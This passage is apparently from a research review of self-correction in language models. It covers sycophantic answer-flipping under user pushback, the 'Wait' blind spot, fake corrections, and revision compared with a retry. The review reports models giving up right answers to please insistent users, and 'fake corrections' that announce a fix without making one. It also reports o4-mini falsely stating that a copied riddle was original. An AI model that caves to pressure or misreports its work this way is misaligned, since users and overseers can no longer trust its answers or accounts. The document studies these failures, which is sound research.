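It is less clear why models apologise so readily. Xie and colleagues suspect it is because the people who rate replies for training prefer agreeable ones. That can't be the whole cause, since Laban and colleagues found the same behaviour in models trained without such ratings.

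#### Models from 2026

Recent open models differ widely in how well they withstand an insistent user. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested four with 30 to 120 billion parameters. They recorded a wrong answer that each model gave from memory, then asked the question again with passages containing the right answer. In some versions the conversation also included the wrong answer, either as an earlier statement by the assistant or as a claim by a user who was "certain" of it and wanted confirmation.

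The insistent user lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for Gemma 4 31B, 3.5 for Qwen3.5 35B, 12.6 for gpt-oss-120b and 32.9 for Nemotron 3 Nano 30B. When the assistant's own turn stated the wrong answer flatly, Nemotron lost 16.1 points and none of the others lost more than about two.

The design can't show whether users have more influence than the model's own earlier words, because the user's version also had different wording and a request to confirm. A cleaner comparison is between two versions in which the assistant was the speaker. Nemotron repeated the wrong answer in 7.5% of replies when the assistant had called it a best guess and in 27.5% when the assistant had stated it as fact, so confident wording had an effect of its own, at least in that model.

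A model can also give up a right answer without adopting the user's. gpt-oss-120b answered 67 questions correctly until the user insisted. It ended up declining to answer 34 of them and giving the user's answer to only 19. A break rate that counts only right and wrong answers would not show this difference.

Commercial models have this problem too. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report from UNESCO and University College London, which found that all 15 models in one test gave up a significant share of their right answers about climate, mostly at the first objection. In *XYEval* (2026), AI agents did worse in most domains when simulated customers kept insisting on an unhelpful suggestion.

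### Exemplars in which the answer survives a challenge

Xie and colleagues also put challenges inside exemplars, which very few studies have done. They used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), a much larger model than those in the table above, and wrote four exemplars for each task. Unlike error-and-revision exemplars, the ones they print for StrategyQA keep the original answer after a challenge. Each shows an answer, the question "Are you sure?", and a reply that starts with a request for a moment to reconsider, goes through some steps and repeats the answer.

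They compared these exemplars with a much simpler remedy, adding "Let's think step by step" to the challenge. The table gives break rates averaged over three wordings of the challenge. In the third task, CoinFlip, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone.

| Remedy | StrategyQA | CoinFlip | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 94% | 67% |
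| Four exemplars | 52% | 60% | 49% |
| "Let's think step by step" in the challenge | 25% | 77% | 8% |
| Both | 28% | 51% | 29% |

The exemplars helped a little on StrategyQA and more on the other two tasks, but the single phrase did far better on StrategyQA and MultiArith. On MultiArith, adding the exemplars to the phrase raised the break rate from 8% to 29%. The phrase may work because it makes the reply start from the problem instead of an apology. Xie and colleagues noticed that with the phrase, ChatGPT often reworked the question step by step, even when it also apologised.

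The gain on CoinFlip is doubtful. The published figures imply that ChatGPT got about 46% of the first answers right without exemplars and only about 14% with them, so the exemplars seem to have made the first answers worse. The experiment also challenged only right answers. If the exemplars had taught ChatGPT to keep every answer, right or wrong, the break rate would have improved, and the results would not have shown that ChatGPT had stopped correcting its wrong answers.

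The exemplars don't always show a sound check. In one, the question is whether Europa has a link to Viennese waltzes. The reply identifies Europa as a moon of Jupiter, then supports the link by citing Europa's connection with Vienna's musical culture. A model could learn a calm, methodical tone from this exemplar but is unlikely to learn how to find an error.

### A neutral request to check

A prompt can ask a model to reconsider without expressing doubt, most simply by repeating the question. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues described earlier, Llama 3 8B changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones when the question was repeated than when it was asked whether it was sure, and it corrected almost as many wrong answers.

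Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They found that self-correction made ChatGPT models and three Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters waver in their intermediate and final answers to simple factual questions. Two remedies were effective, repeating the question and a small amount of fine-tuning. Repeating the question may help because the prompt then ends with the task rather than with the doubt raised by a bare "Are you sure?"

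People tend to ask "Are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake, and models have presumably learned that association from their training text. So even this question, which is worded neutrally and was among the mildest challenges in the FlipFlop experiment, can imply that the answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues used even-handed wording that avoids this implication.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) names fair, unbiased prompts and a temperature of zero as the two conditions for successful self-correction. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next token. Xie and colleagues' results cast doubt on the second condition, at least when the prompt is "Are you sure?", because a temperature of zero didn't consistently protect right answers. At zero, ChatGPT gave up 70% of its right answers on StrategyQA, compared with 67% at its usual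 setting. The break rate of PaLM 2 Bison, a Google model, rose from 6% to 61%, while that of Vicuna 13B fell from 43% to 31%.

### The model's own "wait"

A challenge can also come from within the model's reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears to be their own. In the internal condition, Tsui started the assistant's reply with a wrong answer and had the model continue it. In the external condition, Tsui put the same wrong answer after the question in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply.

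The errors came from three sets of problems. The first has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The second has 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The third, PRM800K-SC, has 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems, with real mistakes made by other language models.

Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

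$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{internal}}}{P_{\text{external}}}$$

where each P is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right answer in that condition. Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of the planted GSM8K errors in the user's message but only 1.9% of those in its own reply, a blind spot of 97%. Across 14 models that were not reasoning models, the average was 64.5%. A model that corrects an error in one place evidently has the knowledge to correct it in the other.

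Adding "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the results on PRM800K-SC for the five models with up to about 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 2.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 65.8% | 5.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6% | 14.1% | 44.2% |
| Phi-4 | 71.4% | 9.2% | 32.8% |
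| Qwen3 14B | 70.5% | 25.4% | 69.6% |

With "Wait" added, Llama and Qwen3 corrected about as many errors in their own replies as in the user's message. The other three models improved but still corrected fewer of their own errors. Other words helped less than "Wait". On the GSM8K set, the 14 models corrected an average of 18% of errors with no added word, 60% with "However", 61% with "But" and 80% with "Wait".

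These are large effects for one word, but every first answer in the benchmark is wrong, so "Wait" works like oracle feedback. The results can't show how many right answers it would turn into wrong ones. "Wait" also makes a model keep writing when it might have stopped. In Tsui's example, the model ends its turn immediately after "The answer is 3." The difference between "Wait" and "However" suggests that continuing isn't the whole explanation, but the experiment has no neutral word to measure how much continuing contributes.

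The effect of the speaker is also much smaller for mistakes a model made itself. Tsui took errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had left uncorrected in their own solutions and moved them to the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Some of these could be lucky second attempts, since there was no control in which the models simply tried again. So the 64.5% figure is a poor estimate of how many of its own mistakes a small model could correct if somebody else presented them.

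#### A direction linked to the speaker

Tsui also looked for a cause inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Let h be the model's internal state at the last token of the error. Averaging the difference between the two conditions over N problems gives a direction in the space of possible states:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{internal}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{external}}\right)$$

Subtracting a multiple of d at one layer moves the model's state towards the one it has when the error is in a user's message. Subtracting three times d raised Llama's recovery rate on the planted GSM8K errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, and Qwen's from 19.0% to 31.4%. A random direction of the same length barely changed either rate. The chat role attached to an error therefore affects whether these models correct it, although role and position in the conversation changed together in the experiment.

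"Wait" barely moved either model along this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way. Tsui suggests that the models learned in pretraining to associate such words with rechecking earlier text. Ordinary instruction-tuning data would do little to strengthen that association. Tsui examined five such datasets, and the typical example in them contained no correction words. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

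#### Inserting doubt into finished working

martianlantern's *Self Doubt Interventions on Chain-of-Thought* (November 2025) tested three reasoning models on GSM8K problems. The models had 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and all were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. After each model finished its working, whether right or wrong, martianlantern inserted the line "Wait! I seem to have made a mistake." at some point in it and had the model continue from there.

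Accuracy rose from about 58% to about 70% in the smallest model, from the mid-70s to the high 70s in the middle one, and from the low to the high 80s in the largest. The inserted line also followed correct working, where it was false, but these gains are net of any right answers that became wrong, so the line apparently did more good than harm.

The baseline had no inserted line, so the gains could come from the extra working that followed the insertion. The author also forced the models to number their steps, which may have lowered the starting scores. The 14-billion-parameter model started well below the score that Avsian and colleagues measured for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of that size. These models had also already learned to check and restart. An ordinary instruction-tuned model might respond to the same line by apologizing and giving a different number.

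### When models resist correct feedback

Although models give up right answers so easily, they often don't accept a true correction, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Feedback Friction*. Large Llama models and Claude 3.7 got up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong answer, the model received feedback based on the answer key, with the final answer masked. Because this oracle feedback followed only wrong answers, accuracy couldn't fall.

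More specific feedback worked better. The simplest version was "The answer is wrong!" For the most detailed version, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and the full solution if there was one, and explained which step had failed. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with these explanations and 46.7% with the simplest feedback, a difference of only eight problems. On the GPQA science questions, the scores were 96.5% and 85.9%.

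GPQA questions have four options, so a model that crossed off each rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt. Given only the bare verdict, Maverick still had 14% of the questions wrong after ten attempts. On multiple-choice tasks, Jiang and colleagues noticed that models often kept returning to the same one or two options. Discarding answers a model had already tried helped, but accuracy fell short of what the feedback should have allowed.

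Jiang and colleagues used another model to classify the errors that remained in Claude 3.7's answers. That model classified 62.8% to 100% of them as failures to use clear, accurate feedback, depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended thinking. They found no link between resistance to feedback and a model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of steps in the problem. They did not test small models.

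The same model can both resist correction and be sycophantic. It can give up an answer just by agreeing with the challenge, but finding the right answer takes knowledge and reasoning it may lack. On a true-or-false question, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, while on a competition problem the model still has to work out the solution. An example that makes a model more willing to drop its answer may therefore not make it better at finding the right one.

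### Which challenge should an exemplar use?

Nobody seems to have tested small models with few-shot examples of corrected mistakes that vary who challenges the answer or how the challenge is worded. Any advice on this is therefore inferred from the experiments above, most of which used no few-shot examples.

The safest wording is probably one that would be reasonable after any answer, right or wrong. It wouldn't disagree, claim authority or suggest another answer. Repeating the question and asking for the steps both seem to help models keep right answers. The sample prompt in the first section uses the challenge "Are you sure? Check each step against the question." On this evidence, the second sentence would be better alone, perhaps with the question repeated after it. The challenge would then be very close to a plain request to solve the problem again, so any gain would need to be compared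 with the gain from a retry.

If the challenge is the model's own "Wait", the exemplars that keep a right answer should contain it too, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the word as a sign of an error. But "Wait" may work partly because of that association, in which case these exemplars would make it less effective. An experimenter could test this by adding "Wait" after every first answer, with and without these exemplars in the prompt, and counting how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong.

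Tsui's results also suggest moving the first answer out of the assistant's turn. The test program could copy it into a new user message as a proposed solution to check, and the exemplars could use the same layout. The message shouldn't endorse the solution, given how the insistent user affected Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b. With this layout, the exemplars also wouldn't show the assistant making mistakes, which a model might imitate. The change would probably help only modestly, since moving real mistakes this way got at most about one in ten corrected.

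The challenge in an exemplar also shouldn't contain more information than the real one will. "You forgot the 30 pencils" would make a clear exemplar, and Jiang and colleagues' results show that specific feedback is easier to use, but nobody will point out the forgotten step in the real question. It would be better to keep the challenge general and have the assistant's reply identify the missing step, since the model will have to do that itself.

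## How can real revision be told from reflective wording?

Genuine revision has to depend on the error being present and repair it more often than a retry would, and a transcript can't establish either condition. An experimenter can test for them with four questions:

1. Does the answer change after the reflective wording?
2. Does the reply describe the error that is really in the first answer?
3. Does the model change its answer because of the error, or would it have changed a right answer too?
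4. Does revision repair more wrong answers than a retry, in which the model answers the question afresh?

Most studies address only one or two of these. Few include a retry, which is the hardest comparison to beat.

### Does the answer change?

Comparing a model's answers before and after reflective wording shows whether it revised, and usually the answer doesn't change. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, which often keep writing after they have reached an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each model on five mathematics benchmarks and had another model mark every line that stated a candidate answer. They counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous candidate, and mostly under 2% replaced a wrong candidate with a right one.

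These percentages understate the value of reflection, because many of the reflections followed answers that were already right. The effect on accuracy is a fairer measure. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reflection in reasoning models therefore repairs some errors, but few relative to the amount of text it adds.

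Their training experiments are more relevant to small instruction-tuned models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on Qwen3-8B's solutions to about 6,000 problems. Each problem had one solution that corrected a wrong candidate and one that only confirmed a right candidate, and they varied the share of corrective solutions from none to all. Llama followed a wrong candidate with a right one 5.0% of the time after training without any corrections, and 5.3% of the time after training only on corrective solutions. For Qwen the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. If thousands of real corrections don't teach a small model to correct itself, a handful in a prompt probably won't either. The comparison is limited, though, because even the solutions without corrections contained plenty of checking.

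Training on solutions with more reflections raised accuracy by about 4 points. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and the reflections added only 0.3 points. Prompts that show a mistake and its correction could also raise a score by improving first answers, without any revision.

Smaller models change course even less often. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used reinforcement learning to further train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They then used GPT-4o to find shifts in the models' reasoning, counting only those that had both a phrase such as "wait" and a real change of method or candidate answer. Only 6.3% of the solutions contained such a shift.

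Solutions with a shift were also less accurate. On MATH problems, Qwen2.5 7B got 28% of them right, compared with 66% of the others. Most of the gap arises because shifts are more common on hard problems, and it shrinks to about 8 points when solutions to the same problem are compared. A model may be more likely to change course when its solution is already going wrong, so even the smaller gap doesn't show that shifts do harm.

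One of their prompts, for cryptic crosswords, includes a worked example of a mistake and its correction. The clue is "Shoe liner at home on fish" (six letters). The sample solution first looks for a word hidden in the clue, then rejects that idea and builds INSOLE from IN ("at home") and SOLE (a fish). The prompt also tells the model to start again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if any check fails. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got about 90% of the clues wrong, yet only 1.2% of its solutions contained a shift. The example's effect is unknown because there is no version of the prompt without it for comparison, but it clearly didn't get the model to reconsider whenever it was wrong.

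### Does the reply describe the real error?

A reply can announce a correction without fixing the error. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), counted how often this happens in Qwen3-8B running as a reasoning model. They inserted a hint that the working contained an error and sorted the responses into three types. In a true correction, the model found the error and fixed it. In a fake correction, it edited the text but kept reasoning from the original mistake. In a refusal, it denied the error or ignored it.

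Reasoning models often write several solutions to a problem in one reply. Even when hints told Qwen3-8B about errors made early on, 32.4% of its responses during the first solution were fake corrections, while 67.1% were true corrections and 0.5% were refusals. During later solutions, 64.2% were fake, 31.1% were refusals and under 5% were true. By then the model had written a great deal that relied on the early errors. A search of the transcripts for "wait" or "I made a mistake" would have counted the fake corrections as revisions.

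Without a hint, later solutions in these tests made right answers wrong more often than they corrected wrong ones. On AIME 2025, among the cases where Qwen3-8B's first or later solutions were wrong, the later ones corrected an error in 5.4% and made a right answer wrong in 15.5%. Kang and colleagues, however, found a small net gain from reflection in the same model. The results may differ because a model can write a wrong later solution and still submit its first answer.

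Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, checked whether a second attempt avoids the fault in the first. They asked eight large models, some of them reasoning models, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions used in psychology. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each new question had to be clear, have a tempting wrong answer and not copy an existing question. Three of the eight models also served as graders. When a question failed, the model that wrote it explained the failure, wrote advice for itself and tried again.

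Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 484 (85%) failed in the same way as the first. Over a quarter of all second attempts succeeded, so roughly 60% of the total repeated the original fault. Some faults were so common that about 75% of the failed attempts would have matched by chance. The models repeated their faults more often than that, but only by 11 percentage points.

In the transcripts, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that is already in the test, and stated that it was not. On its second attempt, it gave the same riddle and justification. It mentioned the rule against copying both times, but this had no effect on what it wrote.

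### Does the change depend on the error?

A model that detects its errors should change wrong answers more often than right ones. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five large models, including one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered a question, then saw the question and its answer again and decided whether to keep it. One task, MalAlgoQA, gives a mathematics question and an answer that may be wrong, and asks which of four explanations would lead to that answer. On this task, the models changed their wrong choices 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, yet their accuracy barely changed. Tao and colleagues conclude that the models could detect errors on this task but couldn't reliably fix them.

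A model can produce a ratio like this without detecting any errors. If a model answers 100 four-option questions, always getting 80 right and choosing at random on the other 20, it will get about 85 right. If it then answers them all again without using its first answers, it will change an average of 3.75 of the 85 right answers, or 4.4%, and 11.25 of the 15 wrong ones, or 75%. It is 17 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one because all its wrong answers are on questions where it chooses at random. It also makes an average of 3.75 repairs and 3.75 breaks, so its expected accuracy stays the same. The differences in the FlipFlop experiment, where models changed wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones, could arise in the same way.

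A better test gives the model a correct solution to a question in one run and a faulty solution to the same question in another. Any difference in the model's behaviour must then come from the fault.

#### Can models sense their own confident errors?

Small models' stated confidence seems to be a poor guide to errors in their working, so it may not help them detect those errors. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters) state their confidence as a number while they solved mathematics problems. From 15,200 attempts, Theron isolated 2,017 errors on problems within the models' reach. At the first error in a solution, average stated confidence was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. It dropped by 10 points or more at fewer than 9% of Llama's errors and fewer than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

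Theron then inserted a confidence of either 10% or 95% at the point of the error. The models corrected the error 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often when the figure was 10%. This is a good control because the two versions have the same layout and differ only in the number. With an added instruction to rethink, the correction rate reached at most 38.5%.

Theron concludes that models are held back by failing to notice errors, not by being unable to fix them. The figures support the claim about noticing better than the claim about fixing, since even the best condition left more than 60% of the errors uncorrected. They also cover only incorrect steps, so they don't show how many correct steps a low number would cause models to get wrong.

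Tao and colleagues also found a limit on repair when they told models whether each of their MalAlgoQA choices was right. A model that rules out its rejected choice and guesses among the other three will be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17%, so they would have done better by guessing among the other three. They may have stuck to the rejected choice or moved to another tempting one.

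Stated confidence is often a poor guide elsewhere too. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models on ten tasks and found that the confidence they express only weakly matches internal signals of confidence. Instruction-tuned models often remained overconfident. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that a model can contain information about its errors that it can't use when assessing its own work. It also cites evidence that models become more confident in an answer when they see it again. If so, a revision prompt may make errors harder to detect just by showing the model its first answer.

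Researchers often measure such signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that the stated confidence of a model that runs on users' own devices averaged about 99%. A classifier that used only what a user can see in the confident answers scored 0.55. Reply length scored 0.68 on GSM8K but only 0.51 on trivia.

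*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. On 100 trivia questions, the confidence two models stated with their answers scored 0.956 and 0.937. These figures are uncertain because the models made only 17 errors between them. Stated confidence may also drop when a model can't recall a fact, but not when its working contains a bad step. For 6 of the 17 errors, three further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. Retrying can't fix these errors, so they would be a good place to look for genuine revision.

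### Does revision beat a retry?

Tao and colleagues found almost no difference between revision and a retry on reasoning tasks. They ran the second pass ten times with the first answer visible to the model and ten times without it. The table gives average accuracy in percent on MalAlgoQA and on TISER, a set of 250 questions about the order of events.

| Model | MalAlgoQA, retry | MalAlgoQA, revision | TISER, retry | TISER, revision |
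|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 73.8 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.7 | 76.2 | 49.4 | 49.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 80.9 | 53.0 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.4 | 79.2 | 52.6 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 54.0 | 53.6 |

Eight of the ten differences are half a point or less. Both exceptions are Claude's, a loss on MalAlgoQA and a gain on TISER. The paper's text reports no case where revision did significantly better than a retry, but its table marks Claude's gain on TISER as significant (p = 0.002). That gain is four or five questions. The test compares repeated runs on the same 250 questions, so it gives little evidence about whether the gain would hold on new ones.

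On a third task, rating film reviews from 1 to 10, revision was worse than a retry for all five models, increasing the mean squared error by 8% to 29%. This was partly because the prompt presented the first rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. With a neutral prompt that asked for a change only if there was a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings and lost less accuracy. The prompts for the other two tasks also attributed the first answer to another annotator. Given Tsui's results, this might have made the models more likely to correct it, but they still did no better than a retry.

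People who followed the same procedure improved their average accuracy from 83.0% to 88.0% on MalAlgoQA and from 38.2% to 40.0% on TISER. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that people correct errors while models just answer again. However, only the models had a retry condition, and a person who reads a question a second time may do better even without seeing the first answer.

Weatherhead and colleagues also included a retry, in which the model replaced its failed questions without writing advice. The retry worked as well as two of the three kinds of advice, a list of keywords and a set of instructions. The third kind, an explanation of the failure, did somewhat better, with 128 failed second attempts compared with 143 for the retry. The advantage of explanations was not significant within six of the eight individual models. The models were also told which questions had failed, so this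 small benefit was measured under oracle feedback.

### When reconsidering raised the score

Some small models improve when prompted to reconsider. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had their models attempt each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, then queried them again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The repair and break rates in the table are calculated from their published counts.

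| Model | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The same words helped both Qwen models and hurt Llama, so their effect depends on the model. The smallest model changed wrong answers to right ones and right answers to wrong ones at the same rate. It gained 8 points only because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The runs for the two larger models covered different numbers of solutions, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

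A plain retry should produce about as many repairs as breaks. Qwen2.5 7B made 2,156 repairs and 1,309 breaks, so the cue did more than prompt another attempt. This doesn't show that the model found its errors, because the cue includes an instruction to work step by step, which can raise accuracy on its own. The experiment didn't test a second pass with that instruction alone.

Apparent self-correction may also be an effect of formatting. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) argues that this accounts for most of it in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Formatting also explained one of the repairs in tingerwu's small experiment. Experimenters can guard against this effect by counting unreadable answers separately in each pass.

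#### Does uncertainty predict when it helps?

If reconsidering helps mainly when a model is unsure, a program could ask for it only then. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely. For a token position t it is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

where p_t(v) is the probability of token v. They averaged this over each first attempt. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the cue raised accuracy from 19.7% to 35.1% on the most uncertain fifth of the attempts and from 35.9% to 41.8% on the rest.

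The pattern didn't hold for the larger models. After controlling for the problem and whether the first answer was right, entropy didn't predict the second result for Qwen2.5 7B (p = 0.76). For Llama 3.1 8B, higher entropy went with slightly worse results (p = 0.005). Even for the smallest model, the same analysis of the full data found no clear link (p = 0.15), although a follow-up with three other cues found a strong one. Uncertainty may therefore be a useful guide for some models, but anyone who relies on it should test it on the model they use. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) sets a sensible standard for such a test, which is that a rule for when to revise should beat both always revising and never revising.

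Larger models have gained from self-correction too. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* found improvements over the first prompt, most consistently on tasks where answers are easy to verify, but it did not compare self-correction with a retry.

### The missing experiment

An experiment with four conditions could show whether examples of a mistake and its correction make small instruction-tuned models actually revise their answers. It should include at least two model families, because the same cue had very different effects on Qwen and Llama.

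| Condition | Exemplars | What the model sees before its second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | Each problem has two correct solutions | The question, a first answer and a neutral request to check it |
| Error and revision | Half correct a wrong answer and half keep a right one, with a sound check each time | The same |
| Mismatched check | The same, but each correction describes a fault that the wrong answer does not have | The same |
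| Retry | As in "correct only" | The question alone |

In the pencil problem from the sample prompt, the error-and-revision exemplar points out the missing subtraction. In the mismatched version, the reply wrongly identifies the multiplication as the error, then gives the same correct solution. The two prompts have the same layout, reflective wording, correct solutions and share of changed answers, and differ only in that the mismatched version doesn't link the correction to the actual error.

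A model might work out the real fault by comparing the wrong solution with the right one, as Alazraki and colleagues' larger models apparently did. The mismatched exemplars could then also teach some revision, and the experiment would understate the value of a sound check. Another version could start with a right answer, announce a mistake and repeat the same answer in different words. That would remove the wrong solutions but also lower the share of exemplars in which the answer changes.

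The experimenter should collect the first answers once, with the correct-only exemplars, and use them in every condition. The request to check must follow both right and wrong answers. Error exemplars might also make a model better at solving problems in general, as they did for some of the models Alazraki and colleagues tested. To allow for this, the experimenter should repeat the retry with the error-and-revision exemplars in the prompt.

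#### Natural and planted errors

The method is meant to repair natural errors, which the model makes itself, but somebody has to decide where each solution went wrong. The experimenter already knows where a planted error is. To plant one, the experimenter takes a correct solution that the model wrote, changes one step and carries the wrong value through to the end. The model then gets the intact solution in one run and the altered one in another, which is the fixed-question test described above.

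A test that plants errors in correct solutions works better with problems that the model solves about half the time. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, it can ignore the altered solution, solve the problem again and seem to repair the error in 95% of cases. On problems it solves half the time, a model that starts from scratch will repair about half of the planted errors and turn about half of the unaltered solutions into wrong ones. A model that finds the altered step has an otherwise correct solution to work from, so it should repair well over half of the errors and mostly leave the unaltered solutions alone.

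Planted errors can't replace a model's own mistakes when testing for revision, since the results of Tsui and of Wu, Kapur and colleagues suggest that success on one doesn't carry over to the other.

The experiment would need about 800 wrong first answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in repair rate between two prompts at the usual 5% significance threshold. This assumes the prompts lead to different results on a quarter of those answers. A model with 71% accuracy makes only about 380 errors on the GSM8K test set, so the experiment would need more problems from elsewhere. It should also use several sets of exemplars, in case one happens to suit the test problems.

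#### What the results would mean

| Result with error-and-revision exemplars | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More repairs than in any other condition, no more breaks, and replies that identify the planted step | Genuine revision |
| More reflective wording, but the same repair and break rates as with correct-only exemplars | The model copied only the wording |
| The same gain as with mismatched checks | The wording or the pairs of wrong and right solutions helped, and the sound checks added nothing |
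| More repairs and more breaks | The model copied the habit of changing its answer |
| The same repair rate as the retry, with as many intact solutions spoiled as a fresh attempt would get wrong | The model solved the problem again |
| More repairs of planted errors only | The model learned to spot artificial slips, but not its own mistakes |

A model that really revises its answers should also correct types of error that no exemplar shows. If the mistake in every exemplar is a missing final subtraction, for instance, the test should include wrong multiplications and misread quantities.

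A small instruction-tuned model will most likely fix more wrong answers but also change more correct answers to wrong ones, as Llama 3 8B did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Kang and colleagues' training results give little reason to expect that better-written corrections would change that. The result is less predictable for Qwen models, which improved when they were simply prompted to reconsider. A mismatched-check condition would be especially informative for these models because it could show whether they need a description of a real error.

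## How does the effect change with model size?

Larger models are better at using a correction from someone else, but they are not reliably better at noticing their own mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested error-and-revision exemplars on models of several sizes from one family. In the closest comparison, by Alazraki and colleagues, error exemplars helped Llama 3 70B solve new problems but hurt Command R, which has half as many parameters. The two models come from different companies and were trained differently, so size may not explain the difference.

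To revise as the exemplars show, a model must follow their format, find the error in its own answer and fix it. If these abilities improve at different rates as model size increases, a larger model could follow the format more closely without becoming more accurate.

### Following the format

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues tried Self-Refine on Vicuna-13B. It could write first answers, but it did not consistently write feedback in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied the feedback themselves, sometimes using the answer key, Vicuna often repeated its answer or invented more conversation instead of following the refinement prompt. The researchers suspected that Vicuna's training on conversations had left it poor at following few-shot prompts. If they were right, the failure is weak evidence about what other models of this size can do.

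*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) gave models worked examples of both solving problems and checking answers. The method worked better in larger models, while smaller ones tended to write text with errors.

Today's small models follow formats better than earlier ones but still need help. The prompts in *More Yap Less Meaning*, which tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, include six exemplars of the answer format and tell the model not to echo them or continue with new ones, presumably because some models did. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) considered having models tag each step of their working, but found that small models often followed such instructions inconsistently.

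Format problems can also make larger models look better at revising than they are. *The Calibration Floor* tested four Qwen3.5 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each model answered, then reviewed its reasoning up to twice, and was told to fix any errors and otherwise keep its answer. The scoring program counted any answer it could not read as wrong. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

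| Model | First answers unreadable | Change after revision | Change from questions with two readable answers | Change when every answer is readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 14.3% | +2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 22.7% | +8.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 18.8% | +10.5 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19.8% | +14.5 | +0.8 | +5.3 |

On questions where the program could read both the first answer and the revision, the two larger models gained almost nothing from revising and the two smaller ones lost accuracy. In the second column of figures, revision appears to help more as models get larger, but most of the gain came from questions where the program could read only the revision.

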